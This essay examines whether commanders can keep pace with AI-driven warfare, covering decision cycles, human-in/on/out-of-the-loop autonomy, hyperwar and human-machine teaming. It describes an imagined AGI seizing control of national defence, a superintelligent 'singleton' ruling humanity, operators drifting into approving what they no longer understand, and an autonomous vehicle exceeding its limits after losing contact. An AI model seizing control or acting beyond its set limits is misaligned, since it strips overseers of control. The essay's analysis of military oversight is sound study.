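# Human Thought and the Speed of AI-Driven War: Whether People, Human-Machine Teams or Enhanced Commanders Can Keep Pace

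## The claim, and what "keeping pace" means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and guide weapons. The software processes information far faster than people can, and for about ten years some military writers have argued that it will eventually make war too fast and too complicated for people to follow. Others think people can keep up, with help from machines or with changes to their brains. A third group thinks the race for speed is a mistake.

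In *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), Ridvan Bariiev of the University of Warsaw makes an unusually strong version of the claim. He expects AI, robotics, biological computing and other technologies to merge and change every part of war at once, as if the rules, board, pieces and players of a chess game all changed during play. He writes that people will still be able to comprehend such a war, roughly as they comprehend Kant's "Thing-in-itself", but will not be able to absorb and process the "avalanche of the events" the way evolving machines will. He expects this world to belong to "cybernetically enhanced humans" and AI-run robots.

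Immanuel Kant held that people know things only as they appear to human senses and concepts. We can think of a thing as it is apart from how it appears to us, the thing-in-itself, but we can never know what it is like.

The comparison is loose, because no amount of extra time or brainpower would lift Kant's limit. Bariiev's limit concerns how much a person can take in and how quickly, so better tools or better brains might raise it, and the machines in his account do not share it. Ben Zweibelson's *War Becoming Phantasmal* comes closer to a Kantian claim, suggesting that future conflict may exceed human comprehension altogether and might even go on where people cannot detect it.

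Bariiev's argument is theoretical and draws on physics, philosophy and science fiction. He does not measure how fast battles run or how fast officers decide. He calls his argument weak where it deals with warfare, and he thinks it is too early to expect Singularity Warfare to take over "in this decade or so". The claim is therefore better treated as a hypothesis, and it will remain vague until someone specifies which tasks people are supposedly too slow to do.

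### The decision cycle

Most military writing about speed starts from the decision cycle, or OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd introduced. The US Marine Corps applies it to any two-sided conflict, from hand-to-hand combat to a clash of large formations.

A crew defending a port against missiles, for example, sees a new track on the radar (observe), works out from its speed and height that it is a cruise missile and not an airliner (orient), chooses to fire (decide) and launches an interceptor (act). The crew then checks whether the interceptor hit, and the cycle starts again. The enemy is going through the same steps. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* opens with the maxim that whoever decides and acts consistently faster gains a "tremendous, often decisive advantage".

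Automation speeds up some of the four steps more than others. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expected it to make observing, orienting and acting much faster. They thought deciding would benefit from better information but would still need a person's judgement and experience.

A made-up example shows why this worries people. Suppose a staff takes 60 minutes to complete one cycle, including 5 for the commander's decision. Machines then make the other three steps ten times faster, cutting them from 55 minutes to 5.5 and the whole cycle to 10.5. The commander's decision still takes 5 minutes, but that is now nearly half the cycle, up from about 8%. Anyone who wants to shorten the cycle further will now look at the commander first.

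The deciding step is no longer entirely human either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a picture of the situation from scattered data, then generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action, which are worked-out plans for a commander to choose from. When a commander picks one of three ranked plans, the software has already determined which three the commander sees.

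### In, on and out of the loop

"The loop" in everyday political use is a vague term. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, treats it as a general way of referring to a decision-making process. The US military's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are more exact, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches their categories to three positions a person can hold:

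- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a target its operator chose still counts.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, an explainer from about 2021, gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in autonomous mode picks out threats by radar and fires.
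- With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without any further human action once somebody has switched it on. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, in these terms.

The hardware alone does not settle which of these applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can fly a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a person in the loop. A change of orders could switch the same drone between the two arrangements.

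Knowing that a person was in the loop also reveals little about when they decided. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected that group, but it no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

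Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although it is often cited as doing so. The policy directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It includes the speed of future war among the reasons completely autonomous systems may become necessary, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That can be true of current practice without contradicting doctrine about future systems, but policy is moving fairly plainly toward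 greater autonomy.

Much of the AI now in military use is not a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision support systems by what happens after the machine produces an answer. An autonomous weapon carries out the attack. A decision support system gives its answer, such as a list of possible targets or a suggested munition, to a person who decides whether to act on it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it.

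That person is a safeguard only if able to challenge the output, and Blanchard and Bruun worry that users may come to approve it passively. They also note that the distinction between the two kinds of system is not always clear. For example, the Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

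### Three levels of war

Armies distinguish three levels of decision, and the time available depends heavily on the level. A ship's captain makes a tactical decision when choosing whether to fire on an approaching aircraft, and may have less than a minute. A theatre commander makes an operational decision when choosing whether to send the reserves to a river crossing this week or hold them back, and usually has hours or days. A government makes a strategic decision when choosing whether to accept a ceasefire.

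Military Review, a US Army journal, describes the levels of war as a way to link tactical actions to national objectives, with no fixed boundaries between them. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), says that tactical operations without the higher levels become "a series of disconnected and unfocused actions". The Australian Army Research Centre adds that tactical success does not guarantee strategic success. An army could therefore win every exchange at machine speed, meaning that systems act on one another faster than a person could intervene, and still lose the war.

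A common answer to the speed problem is to divide decisions by level. The American Security Project expected machines to take over tactical decisions while people kept the strategic ones. This division may be too neat. Simonetti and Tripodi observe that modern networks let distant leaders watch and direct a single engagement, so the operational level between strategy and tactics may disappear. A minister who follows a drone's camera and gives orders to its crew is doing tactical work, and has only as much time to decide as the crew does.

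### Three senses of keeping pace

People who say that humans cannot keep pace may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a person cannot react in time. The missile arrives before anyone can look at the screen, understand it and press a button. This is a question of seconds and human reaction time, and it is the easiest of the three meanings to measure.

The claim that people cannot keep pace may mean that they cannot check what a machine proposes. For example, software infers from thousands of phone records that someone is a fighter, and an analyst has to judge whether the inference is sound. Extra time helps only if the analyst can see the evidence and tell good evidence from bad.

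Or they may mean that a person cannot understand why the enemy is acting as it is, where the fighting is heading, or whether it still serves any purpose. This is closest to what Bariiev means, although he thinks people will keep some grasp of the whole and lose the detail.

A person can fail at one of these and manage another. The crew of a Phalanx gun may be too slow to aim at each incoming missile, yet they know what is happening and why, and can decide the day before when to switch the gun to automatic. The analyst with the phone records may have all week and still be unable to say whether the name belongs on the list. A general may approve every strike on time, after careful checks that each target is genuine, without realising that the strikes together are about to bring a neighbouring state into the war.

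So a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. A drug that cuts a tenth of a second from an operator's reactions will not help the analyst, who would benefit a good deal from a clear display of the software's evidence. A crew with four seconds left would have no time to use that display.

The disputes divide along the same lines. Arguments over missile defence and drone swarms are mostly about reaction, while the argument over AI-generated target lists in Gaza is mostly about checking. The fear that automated forces could draw two governments into a war neither chose is about understanding.

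### Latency and throughput

Speed is also ambiguous. It can mean latency, the time one decision takes from first information to action, or throughput, the number of decisions an organisation completes in a given time.

Suppose a targeting team needs two hours per target and works around the clock, completing 12 targets a day. Ten such teams working in parallel complete 120, so throughput rises tenfold, but each decision still takes two hours. That may be all the army needs if the targets are bridges, which don't move, but if the enemy moves its rocket launchers every 30 minutes, all ten teams will miss them.

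The two also interact, which puts pressure on the person doing the checking. Suppose software nominates 20 targets an hour and one officer must approve each. At five minutes apiece, the officer gets through 12, and the queue grows by eight every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 64 nominations are waiting, and the last will wait more than five hours. To keep up, the officer would have to spend no more than three minutes on each. The alternatives are to add officers, let the queue grow, or stop checking some of the nominations. An officer can therefore fall behind because there is too much to approve, even when nothing happens at machine speed.

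According to NDTV, the Pentagon promises in its new doctrine that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", which is a matter of latency, and raise the "tempo of operations", which is closer to throughput. Hiring more people can raise throughput, but it does little for latency once a decision has to come faster than one person can make it.

### Four positions

Some writers hold that people will have to leave the decision cycle. They expect either "hyperwar", John Allen and Amir Husain's term for war with almost no human decisions in the cycle, or a "battlefield singularity", after which human thought can no longer keep up with combat. Others hold that people and machines can keep pace together if each does the work that suits it. A third view is that people must raise their own mental performance with drugs, brain stimulation or brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals directly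 between a brain and a computer. Bariiev's enhanced humans belong with this view. A fourth view is that judgement matters more than speed and that armed forces can limit the pace, for example by designing autonomous systems to run at human speed, an option in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*.

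## The view that humans will have to leave the decision cycle

Thomas Adams made an early case for this view in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He argued that military systems were becoming too fast, small, numerous and complex for people to direct. *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, published the article and reprinted it in 2011.

Later writers have focused on speed, but Adams's other reasons would hold even in a slow war. Nobody can steer ten thousand drones one by one, no matter how much time they have. A network of sensors and weapons can also be so complicated that its operators cannot predict what it will do when one part fails.

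Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) explains why numbers are a problem. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, points out that armies organize their units around what one person can manage. A squad has roughly seven to fourteen soldiers, about as many as most team sports put on the field, and each higher level of command usually groups three to five smaller units.

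Orders take time to pass down a long chain of command. If each commander directs four subordinates, an army needs seven levels of command and about 3,300 commanders to give individual orders to 10,000 drones. If each level takes 30 seconds to pass an order down, the drones receive it three and a half minutes after the general gives it.

AI could coordinate thousands of drones at once without a command hierarchy. In a swarm, each drone moves independently and adjusts to the others. Scharre expects people to set the swarm's goals, watch it and perhaps step in, while machines carry out the operation.

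In a 2016 article, Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army command college, predicted that combat would speed up until it reached a "singularity", a threshold past which the human brain could no longer handle the changing situation and people would have to hand most decisions to machines. Elsa Kania brought the idea to English-language readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) planned to use AI.

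Bariiev quotes more of the article and attributes it to China's defence ministry, though his footnote gives Chen as the author. The difference matters because one scholar's forecast is weak evidence of what the PLA intends. Chen's end state is also milder than "singularity" suggests, because he keeps people on the loop, mostly observing and occasionally intervening.

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, went further in 2017 with the idea of "hyperwar". In their later book, excerpted in Force India's *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, they say hyperwar is new because of the speed that comes from automating decisions and because of concurrency, AI's ability to run a great many actions at the same time.

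Husain also gave reasons other than decision time for removing people. He told C4ISRNET that a fighter aircraft without a cockpit can make turns that would injure a pilot, so an old aircraft flown by software might beat a newer one with a person inside. Rich countries have long had an edge because they can afford to train their pilots well. Software can learn in simulation and never gets tired, so he expects that edge to shrink.

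Even so, Husain expected commanders to keep supplying intent, and he said that the choice to start a war rests with humans. He also thought that a person might still be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts.

Scharre's main addition is the question of what happens after the threshold. If machines fight faster than anyone can follow, leaders may lose control of the course of the war as well as of individual battles. They might choose to start a war and then be unable to limit or stop it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody has good answers for how to end a war that runs at superhuman speed.

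### The argument in four steps

These writers emphasise different things, but they share an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Between forces of similar strength, the side with the faster decision cycle wins. This is an empirical claim about combat.
2. Once machines perform the other steps, the human step limits how fast the cycle can run. This is also empirical, and the answer may differ from one military task to another.
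3. At least one capable rival will remove the human step. This is a prediction about what another government will choose to do.
4. So a side that keeps the human step will lose. This is the conclusion, and it depends on a further empirical assumption, which is that the machines' extra mistakes will cost less than their speed gains.

The argument is powerful because it holds even if nobody wants the outcome. Scharre recalls Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States should do if its competitors field "Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Generals who distrust the machines might still feel they had to match them. Bariiev argues more generally that no state can let its adversaries gain technological superiority without risking its security and possibly its survival. He concludes that a collective wish to slow down would make no difference.

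Two states deciding whether to keep people in the decision cycle may face a prisoner's dilemma. If both remove people, neither gains a speed advantage over the other and both lose some control over their forces, so both are worse off than if they had kept people in. Yet if a fully automated force reliably beats one that waits for human approval, each state does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up in the worse position, even though each understands the problem.

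That result depends on the payoffs. If automated forces make serious enough mistakes, a state would keep its people in the cycle as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. Both states can then hold back from full automation, and the difficulty is finding out what the other has done. This situation is much more hopeful, and writers who treat full automation as inevitable rarely explain why they rule it out.

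### On, behind and under the loop

Ben Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023) follows the change further into the future than the others do. Its title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound like slow whale song to advanced AI.

Zweibelson describes people first in the loop and then *on* it. His example of people on the loop is a defence system that shoots down incoming rockets by itself but waits for an operator if it detects something as large as an aircraft.

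People then fall *behind* the loop, his term for trailing a system that decides faster than anyone can follow. He uses it in place of the usual "out of the loop". An operator behind the loop might learn what the system has done only afterwards.

Finally, people may end up *under* the loop. A superintelligent AI no longer carries out tasks that people give it and instead makes all the essential decisions for human civilisation, including those about war. Ordinary people live under its protection or oppression. Zweibelson calls such a sole authority a "singleton", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks radically enhanced humans might also fill this role.

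The evidence that humans will move from being on the loop to being under it is weaker, because that claim is about machines governing people, while the four-step argument is about military competition. Even if every step is right, it does not follow that a machine that wins battles will end up running a civilisation.

Zweibelson's distinction between *witting* and *unwitting* participation is more useful for the near future. Witting participants understand how they and the machine reach decisions together, while unwitting ones cannot follow what is happening because the machine is too fast, too clever or doing too many things at once. He treats willingness separately, so someone can willingly work with a system they don't understand.

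He expects people to drift in that direction. If human-machine teams get good results, people become more willing to rely on the machines, and as the machines become more capable, their human partners gradually stop understanding them.

An air-defence officer might at first read the radar data behind each of her software's recommendations and reject one in twenty. As the software improves, most of her rejections turn out to be mistakes, and her unit gives her more screens to watch. After ten years she still approves each engagement but can no longer explain any of them.

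Nobody in this example decides to remove the officer, and she is still formally in the loop. If a treaty required human approval for every attack, a state that dismissed its operators would violate it, but a state whose operators had stopped understanding what they were approving would not.

### Lacey's three propositions

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the most uncompromising recent case in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He offers three propositions about wars after 2030:

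1. AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the most decisive early engagements.
2. Any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose.
3. If both of those are true, military professionals need to understand war more deeply than ever.

Lacey says the propositions require artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as humans. But he thinks it will make little difference to military planners if AGI arrives decades late or never, because the US military has enough recorded exercises, tests and simulations to train AI that is very good at war. So his case rests on AI that can run a military campaign, whether or not it matches humans at other tasks.

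Lacey thinks most analysts imagine battles that are far too small. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was pleased to find that one person could control 110 drones, and China then announced a figure of 200. He pictures thousands of swarms with thousands of drones in each, while millions of software agents attack and defend computer networks and satellites.

The chain of command he describes is also made of software. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, a tactical agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If the whole swarm is lost, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere. An agent above that one could abandon the Taiwan Strait if it identified a better opportunity in another region. The systems also analyze their own performance and reprogram themselves, and he suggests they might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the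 first day.

All of these agents work from the commander's intent. In today's armies this intent can be a short statement of purpose, but Lacey expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages and become the war plan. Once the commander has given it to the machines, there is no time to give another order, hence the phrase "humanity's last order".

This is why Lacey thinks the study of war will matter more once machines do the fighting. Until now, officers could learn during a war and correct a bad plan. In the war Lacey expects, the decisive battles end before anyone has learned anything, so the staff has to foresee what could go wrong and write it down beforehand. Past plans could also leave a lot out because commanders trusted their subordinates to know, for example, not to destroy a hospital to reach one gun. Lacey expects machines to pursue the commander's intent without moral considerations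 unless someone has included them in the plan.

If an AI can do every cognitive task at least as well as a human, it should also be better at studying war and foreseeing what might go wrong. Lacey partly accepts this, since he has teams of people and AI write the intent and test it in thousands of simulations. His third proposition is much stronger if the officers' job is to judge whether a plan serves the country's purposes. They would need to understand war well enough to notice when a plan would win the battle but ruin the peace that follows.

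He also leaves humans a larger role than his second proposition suggests. He writes that humans must make the decision to start a war, given the history of false alarms that nearly led to nuclear war, although defences must be able to respond to an attack without waiting for a president. If the loser of the machine battle refuses to give up, or both sides run out of drones, soldiers will have to fight on the ground. He warns that AGI systems could be brittle, failing in situations outside their training data.

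Lacey's evidence from current wars is too weak to support his scenario. He cites the speed at which AI-assisted planners struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. But Iran had no comparable automated force, so we can't infer from that speed whether a side that keeps human approval loses to one that doesn't.

### How soon

Zweibelson wrote in 2023 that general AI was "decades away, if ever possible". He expected humans to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. His chart, which he called largely hypothetical, shows people slipping from witting to unwitting between about 2040 and 2080, and superintelligent entities taking over between 2075 and 2100. He imagined a faster timeline in his fictional *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, where an American AGI seizes control of national defence on 27 May 2030 and a war with its Chinese counterpart follows within hours.

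Forecasters now expect general AI much sooner than he did. Lacey cites the heads of several AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts it for 2029 or 2030, Sam Altman of OpenAI for before 2030, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk for 2026 or early 2027. Lacey allows for their optimism by doubling the longest predicted wait, which gives 2035.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, also expects such AI within years, so the estimate of "decades away" now looks badly out of date.

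In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre expected the next five to ten years to bring more drones and a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons, with the time to get targeting data to artillery falling from hours to minutes. He expected small tactical swarms in 15 to 20 years and something like hyperwar in 30 or 40, though much earlier in cyberspace. His employer, the Center for a New American Security, implied a shorter timeline in its summary, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), which describes us as "hurtling toward" a battlefield singularity.

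If general AI arrives by about 2030, it would probably shorten Scharre's schedule as well, though it is hard to say by how much. Armies would still have to build the drones, change their organisation and find out what works, which Scharre thinks they never really know until they fight a war. Lacey replies that production is a smaller obstacle than it looks, since Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's.

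Past forecasts give little guidance. Lacey compares the people who dismiss his scenario to those who laughed at Jan Bloch, who before the First World War predicted endless trench warfare and enormous slaughter. But *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) notes that analysts were already arguing in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in future combat. In Armed Forces Journal's *Who decides* (2007), Major Daniel Davis called it "delusional" to suggest that algorithms might make life-and-death decisions within 12 years or so. He was too confident, given the weapons now in use.

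### Who wants this to happen

Only some of these writers are advocates. Husain has written that since he and Allen described hyperwar, he has aimed to encourage the organisational change it requires. He was also running a company that sold AI, which is a reason to check his claims carefully. According to NSI's summary of a talk the two men gave in December 2021, Allen wanted quick movement through the decision cycle to be a critical part of American strategy.

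Husain still wanted a balance. He told C4ISRNET that too little human control too soon would compromise safety and transparency, and that too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies.

Lacey advises the United States to prepare for a change he thinks it cannot prevent. He shows no sign of liking it, and hopes that enemy machines will have moral limits too. Zweibelson warns his readers and discusses how states and protest movements might resist.

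Scharre predicts the battlefield singularity but opposes it. In *Four Battlegrounds* he calls war beyond human control a "profound and troubling development", and he told 80,000 Hours that keeping human control is essential. He would like some kind of speed limit on war but doesn't know how to make one work.

### Where the argument could fail

In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, a conversation with Nuño Sempere, Scharre's example of a faster decision cycle winning is the American advance on Baghdad in 2003. US forces moved quickly while precision bombing disrupted Iraqi command, and an army in Iraq's position keeps responding to what happened six hours ago. But both sides relied on human staffs, the Americans had far better equipment, and the gap was measured in hours, so the example is weak evidence about the value of going from minutes to microseconds.

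The best objection to this view is that speed was never the main point of the decision cycle. An article in the Small Wars Journal archive argues that John Boyd's loop is not about deciding faster, because the best decision depends on what the opponent decides. A force that misreads its enemy will only make its mistakes sooner if it acts instantly. Johnson (2022) criticises plans to automate command by drawing on Boyd's emphasis on orientation, the step in which people interpret what they see.

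I expect this objection to weaken somewhat as AI gets better at interpretation, but it counts against treating speed as valuable in itself. Designers could test the premise in wargames where both sides have equal forces and differ only in how long they take to decide and how often they decide wrongly.

Human approval slows an attack proportionally more when the rest of the attack is fast. Physical movement often takes longer than the decision, and Scharre points out that AI will not make missiles or aircraft dramatically faster. A missile may take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles could last several hours, and even a rapid ground invasion would take days. If approval takes five minutes and the flight takes 20, removing the human shortens the attack from 25 minutes to 20. In a cyberattack that takes effect within seconds, the same five minutes would be almost the whole cycle.

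People can also decide in advance. In Lacey's own scenario, a human gives the last order before the battle, so speed need not remove human direction altogether, though it does remove the chance to change one's mind. Detailed time records from real operations would help by showing how much of the time between detecting and hitting a target was spent on human approval, and how much on communications and movement.

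**A rival will remove the human step.** Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. Kania thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop, but that it was probably worried about controllability. The Chinese Communist Party puts so much effort into controlling its army that it has reason to hesitate before handing decisions to software. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that Chinese researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development, though a distant one, and lists political risk and bias among the difficulties.

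The Chinese discussion continued in January 2025, when the PLA's newspaper published an article translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in a long-running column on AI in war. Such articles show what Chinese officers are thinking about, but a state's purchases, exercises and orders to its units would be better evidence of what it will do.

States sometimes refuse a weapon even when they suspect that a rival has it. Scharre's example is biological weapons, which the United States has given up because they could too easily hurt the side that used them. He also notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are hard to check because inspectors can count missile silos, but whether a person really controls a weapon depends on software and procedures that no military will show its rivals.

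The argument that whoever keeps the human step loses fails if the machines' mistakes do more harm than the time they save does good. The record of automated air defence is short but includes serious errors. Scharre mentions incidents in 2003 in which Patriot systems hit friendly forces. An enemy may also cause mistakes on purpose, and a force that has removed its human step has fewer people in a position to notice. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues for keeping tools that let people take back control from hacked algorithms.

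Davis raised a different objection in 2007, arguing that advantages in weapons don't last. Hiram Maxim showed his machine gun to the British Army in 1885. Half a dozen other European countries had adopted it within five years, and by the First World War both sides had equivalent guns. On this view, the first country to automate would gain a short lead and then face an enemy with the same machines.

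The machine gun is an awkward example for Davis, though, because no European army could safely have gone without it in 1914. People who expect humans to leave the decision cycle make the same claim about automation. Davis's history is a good reason to doubt that automation will bring a lasting advantage, but a poor argument for refusing to adopt it.

Field trials could answer more of this question than history can. An army could run the same force against the same opponent with and without human approval, while the opponent tries to deceive the software, and count all the losses, including the force's own aircraft and the civilians it hits by mistake. If the automated force still does much better, the case for taking humans out of the decision cycle will be hard to reject for that kind of battle. If it loses most of its advantage once the deception starts, Work's Terminators are less of a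 threat than they seem.

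## The view that humans and machines can keep pace together

People who favour human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems each do part of a military task, accept that nobody can think as fast as a computer, but don't believe commanders need to. They argue that a captain who sets the rules for her ship's guns today has already made her decision when the guns fire tomorrow. Similarly, a general can leave thousands of quick choices to machines and make only the few that decide the campaign.

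Scharre gave this view its best-known image, the centaur, with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In "centaur warfighting", people direct the machines and supply judgement, while the machines supply sensors and fast reactions. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes one of his models for this teamwork, C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can work without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

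Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College reject this view but set out its logic fairly. People and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so a team that combines them should do better than either alone.

That conclusion fails if the team loses more by waiting for its human member than it gains from that person's judgement. The person can shorten the wait by approving proposals the machine has already worked out, setting rules for the machine in advance, or keeping only the decisions that leave enough time.

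An invented case helps to compare these. A warship is escorting tankers through a strait when 40 attack drones fly at it together at 50 metres per second. Radar picks them up 15 kilometres away, so they will arrive in five minutes. The ship has guns and 60 interceptor missiles, and a civilian helicopter is flying somewhere nearby.

### The machine proposes and a person approves

The Pentagon already uses this arrangement. According to *The Machine Staff* in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people still select the targets. In a two-week Air Force trial, planning software took less than a minute to do work that took human planners about 19 minutes.

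Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that all the command's AI agents currently work with a human in the loop and check in with a human team every day. A governance board watches how an agent performs a task, then decides whether it may do that task unsupervised. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check uses up little of the time saved.

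But the person who approves still limits how fast the cycle can run. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* illustrates this with the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. One industry tracker found that the average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. It projects an average of one minute by 2028, which would hardly give a person time to approve a repair.

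Before the attack, the escort ship's captain decides little except who may approve shots. During the attack, the software ranks the drones and recommends a weapon for each, and an officer approves the shots one by one. At ten seconds each, 40 approvals take 400 seconds, but the drones arrive after 300, so at least ten reach the ship before the officer gets to them. Afterwards, the navy has a record of who approved each shot.

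The same procedure would work well against four drones, since the officer would finish in 40 seconds. It would also work against 40 if the officer approved them all at once, but if the software had mistaken the helicopter for a drone, that approval would cover the helicopter too.

### Command by intent

The alternative is to decide before the attack. A person gives the machine a purpose, limits and stopping conditions, and the machine acts within them.

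*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes commanding a robot vehicle by intent from controlling it directly. Under direct control, a person chooses the vehicle's route and can intervene at any moment, which takes constant attention and a working radio link. A person who commands by intent lets the vehicle choose its own route, after specifying what it must achieve and why, how much risk is acceptable, and when it must report back.

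Armies already run human units this way. The practice, called mission command, originated in the Prussian army some 150 years ago, and Australian doctrine condenses it to "what not how". Hepworth and colleagues want to extend it to machines because "meaningful human control", the usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons, requires close supervision. Such supervision sacrifices much of the machine's speed and relies on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

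Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and the initiative of subordinates, and it is less clear how much of this machines can manage. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that machines could not take part in mutual trust and could only partly manage understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change the answer for those four to "yes", with some qualifications. They cite recent progress in AI, but they demonstrate the change with a fictional story, so it is still an untested proposal.

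RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) observes that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. Part of the difficulty with a machine is that it has to get this shared experience from another source.

In the story, an autonomous vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander a fast exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow hidden one. She picks the partly covered route and prioritizes concealment over speed. If a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her and make a recommendation.

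Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, finds that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working properly, and most people would want a human driver to do the same. But it is risky as a general rule for machines. If a machine may exceed its limits when it loses contact, an enemy can loosen those limits by jamming the radio. That may be acceptable for an ambulance, but a commander would probably want a lost link to narrow what an armed drone may do.

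In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, a National Defense University paper, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) apply a similar idea to the decision cycle. They write that machines currently gather and process data at the start of the cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people work continuously in between. The staff samples the situation only a few times, mostly early on, so its picture may be out of date by the time it acts. The paper proposes moving the person above the cycle to set the intent, parameters and engagement criteria, while machines observe, orient and act at their own speed.

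They still leave the decision itself to humans, because giving it to machines would leave too little accountability for the use of force. So they move only partly towards deciding in advance, and their design would still make the escort ship wait for a person to decide.

This view better suits its proponents' own subject, cognitive warfare, which is the contest to influence how people think and behave and often allows days for a response. Suppose a hostile rumour appears on Monday and a commander's staff answers it on Thursday, by which time it has changed. If software keeps tracking the rumour, the commander can take just as long and still answer the current version. Keeping pace here means staying up to date, which doesn't require anyone to decide faster.

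White (2026), also of the Army War College, would let machines act without a person's approval in the fastest cases. *Untying the OODA Loop* describes systems that predict what a target will do and act automatically once their confidence passes a preset level. White counts the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome air defences among them. A person sets the level beforehand, which he calls putting "humans before the loop". He wants it set near certainty in an ambiguous crisis and lower in a fast defensive battle.

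The level should vary because the harm from each kind of mistake varies. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a hostile one through, and *F* the harm from shooting down a harmless one. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing an attack drone does nine times as much harm as shooting down one of the navy's own drones, the system should fire when *p* is above 10%. If shooting down a neutral state's aircraft could start a war, and would be 99 times as bad as taking the hit, the system should fire only when *p* is above 99%.

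Software can do this sum instantly, but the values of *F* and *M* are moral and political judgements, which a commander can think about for a week. The sum also assumes that software reporting 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that targeting algorithms give confident wrong answers in environments unlike those they were trained on.

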